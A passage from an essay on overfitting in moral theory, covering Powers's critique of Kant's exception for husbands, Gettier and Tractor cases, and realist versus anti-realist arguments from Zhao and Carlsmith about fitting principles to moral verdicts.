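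Powers's main example of overfitting is Kant. Under one version of his central principle, we must treat humanity in every person as an end, and never merely as a means. This principle makes no distinction between men and women, yet Kant accepted the husband's superiority over his wife, which people around him thought unremarkable. Powers suggests that we can see his view as a general principle with an extra parameter, added to match their judgement. She doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way.

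She finds four faults in overfitted models:

- They contain ad hoc parts, and they get credit for fitting data that they were altered to fit.
- They could have fitted almost anything, so their fit isn't informative and may suggest connections that don't exist.
- They predict badly. The clause about husbands would also approve of unequal pay and of excluding women from public life.
- They don't help to tell good data from bad, because they adapt to a false verdict instead of conflicting with it.

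For the second fault, she relies on Timothy Williamson, who says that a model with too many adjustable parts fits data easily but gives no insight. She also draws on Jonathan Weinberg. Both philosophers apply the idea to Edmund Gettier's cases, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Most philosophers deny that such a belief is knowledge. Weinberg wonders whether such odd cases should count against the simple theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Williamson later defends Gettier's conclusion on other grounds. According to Daniel Greco's 2025 review, the case studies in Williamson's book on the subject, *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, come from metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language. Powers extends the worry to ethics.

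The Kant example is persuasive partly because we already know that the exception for husbands is wrong. Adding that exception to Kant's principle looks much like adding an exception for transplants to "save as many lives as possible". Powers says that accommodating the transplant verdict doesn't seem suspect and accommodating the marriage verdict does, "whatever it is that makes those other pairs bad". But someone in Kant's position would have needed to know what makes them bad. The form of the model could at most have given him a reason to look again. That would still have been of some use, as he did wonder whether the inequality of husband and wife conflicted with their equality as partners.

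### Why the usual tests help so little

Powers doubts that testing a model on held-back data would work in ethics, since it isn't clear which verdicts to hold back or whether we have enough good ones to spare. A deeper problem is that, although the test would expose a principle fitted to one person's passing moods, a principle fitted to a prejudice everyone shares would pass, because the held-back verdicts would reflect the same prejudice. If the host had fitted Kant's principle, with its clause about husbands, to half of eighteenth-century Königsberg's verdicts on marriage, the principle would probably have predicted the other half very well.

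Another test is to compare several models and suspect the one that disagrees with the rest. Moral theories agree about easy cases such as breaking a promise for no reason. They disagree about harming one person to save many, which is where we want help. Powers thinks it would clearly be a mistake to settle such cases by counting theories. She would use simplicity only to break ties, since a more complicated model may explain more.

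Powers offers no independent way to check a moral model, as a forecaster can check a prediction of clouds by looking at the sky, so she proposes restricting the data. She prefers to restrict the cases rather than fit only correct verdicts, which would amount to telling ethicists to get better at ethics. She thinks we should be most willing to revise a model to fit cases that a simple rule can generate and that all call for the same kind of evaluation. Gettier cases qualify, since her students can invent new ones in five minutes. The side track and footbridge cases both come from the rule "harm one to save many", so we should take both seriously when modelling such choices.

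In Frances Kamm's *Tractor Case*, the five people on the track are also in the path of a deadly tractor, and diverting the trolley kills a person whose body stops the tractor. If a model gives a strange answer here, Powers says, perhaps we should conclude that it was a mistake to apply the model to this case. A moral law, unlike a model, would have to get the case right.

Her restriction would keep ethicists from adding a clause for every strange new case. But it can also discard useful evidence, because strange cases often separate two features that normally go together, as a sweet drink without cream would for the host. We can use the Tractor Case to test whether it matters that the victim's death serves a purpose when the bystander would be diverting the trolley anyway. The restriction also wouldn't have helped Kant, because "a marriage in which the husband has authority over the wife"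 is a simple rule that generates any number of cases, all of which call for moral evaluation. Powers doesn't claim her test is complete, and she accepts that some of the cases it excludes may matter for other reasons.

### If there is no truth to fit

All these arguments treat verdicts as imperfect measurements of something. *Moral realists*, in a broad sense, believe that there are moral truths to measure, and *anti-realists* deny it. One reader of *Minimal Morality* objected that without a right answer there can't be an error rate. Overfitting would then seem impossible too, because it means fitting the errors in the data.

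*Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, by Michael Zhao, develops this into an argument that only realists have a good reason to give up verdicts for a simpler theory. Suppose we judge that five kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, are all wrong. If each depends on a separate duty, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of right and wrong, and only one matches our verdicts. If a single feature explains them all and there are three candidates for it, there are only three possibilities, one of which matches. If the possibilities under each theory are equally likely, our verdicts are about 11 times as probable under the unified theory. A realist can weigh this against the verdicts that the unified theory contradicts, because both affect how likely the theory is to be true.

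An anti-realist has no such common measure. She might say that simple theories are easier to use, but Zhao replies that people make most everyday moral judgements without effort, while applying utilitarianism can require very difficult calculations. He also thinks that convenience is the wrong kind of reason for believing that we may kill one person to save five. He suggests that it could at most break a tie between theories that fit our judgements equally well.

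In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Joe Carlsmith, who favours anti-realism, considers someone who follows her intuitions case by case, without fitting a general principle to them. A statistician would call the resulting pattern overfitted, but Carlsmith asks why she should care if there are no independent moral facts behind her intuitions.

The anti-realist's best answer is probably that verdicts can be unreliable guides to a person's own values. Nora might approve of a policy with a 90 per cent chance of success but reject the same policy when she hears that it has a 10 per cent chance of failure. She can't act on both verdicts, and at least one depends on wording that she would presumably dismiss as irrelevant. We could count a verdict as an error if she would give it up after thinking clearly. A principle overfits if it follows such verdicts, and the host can test it against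 her considered verdicts. This makes the task much like inferring her preferences, including the problem of deciding which of her reflections to trust.

Under this standard, a slaveholder's verdicts also contain no error if they would survive all his reflection. Realists want to say that he is still wrong about slavery, and their view allows it. The anti-realist can condemn him by her own values, but she can't say that his principle fits his data badly.

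In the sequel, *Seeing more whole* (2023), Carlsmith gives a different reason for drawing curves, which is to find out what one is doing and choose whether to continue. His example is a diner eating pork chops who is horrified to hear of a man keeping a dog in a cramped crate until he slaughters it. The diner then remembers that farms treat pigs in much the same way, but this doesn't upset him. He wonders whether he only cares about animals with soft fur, so he imagines a hippo in the crate. The hippo upsets him too, so fur can't be the explanation.

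A curve that fitted all of the diner's reactions would include an exception for pigs. It might be a perfectly accurate description of him today. But once he has seen the exception, he may not want to keep it, and he will have to decide that himself, even with more data about his reactions.
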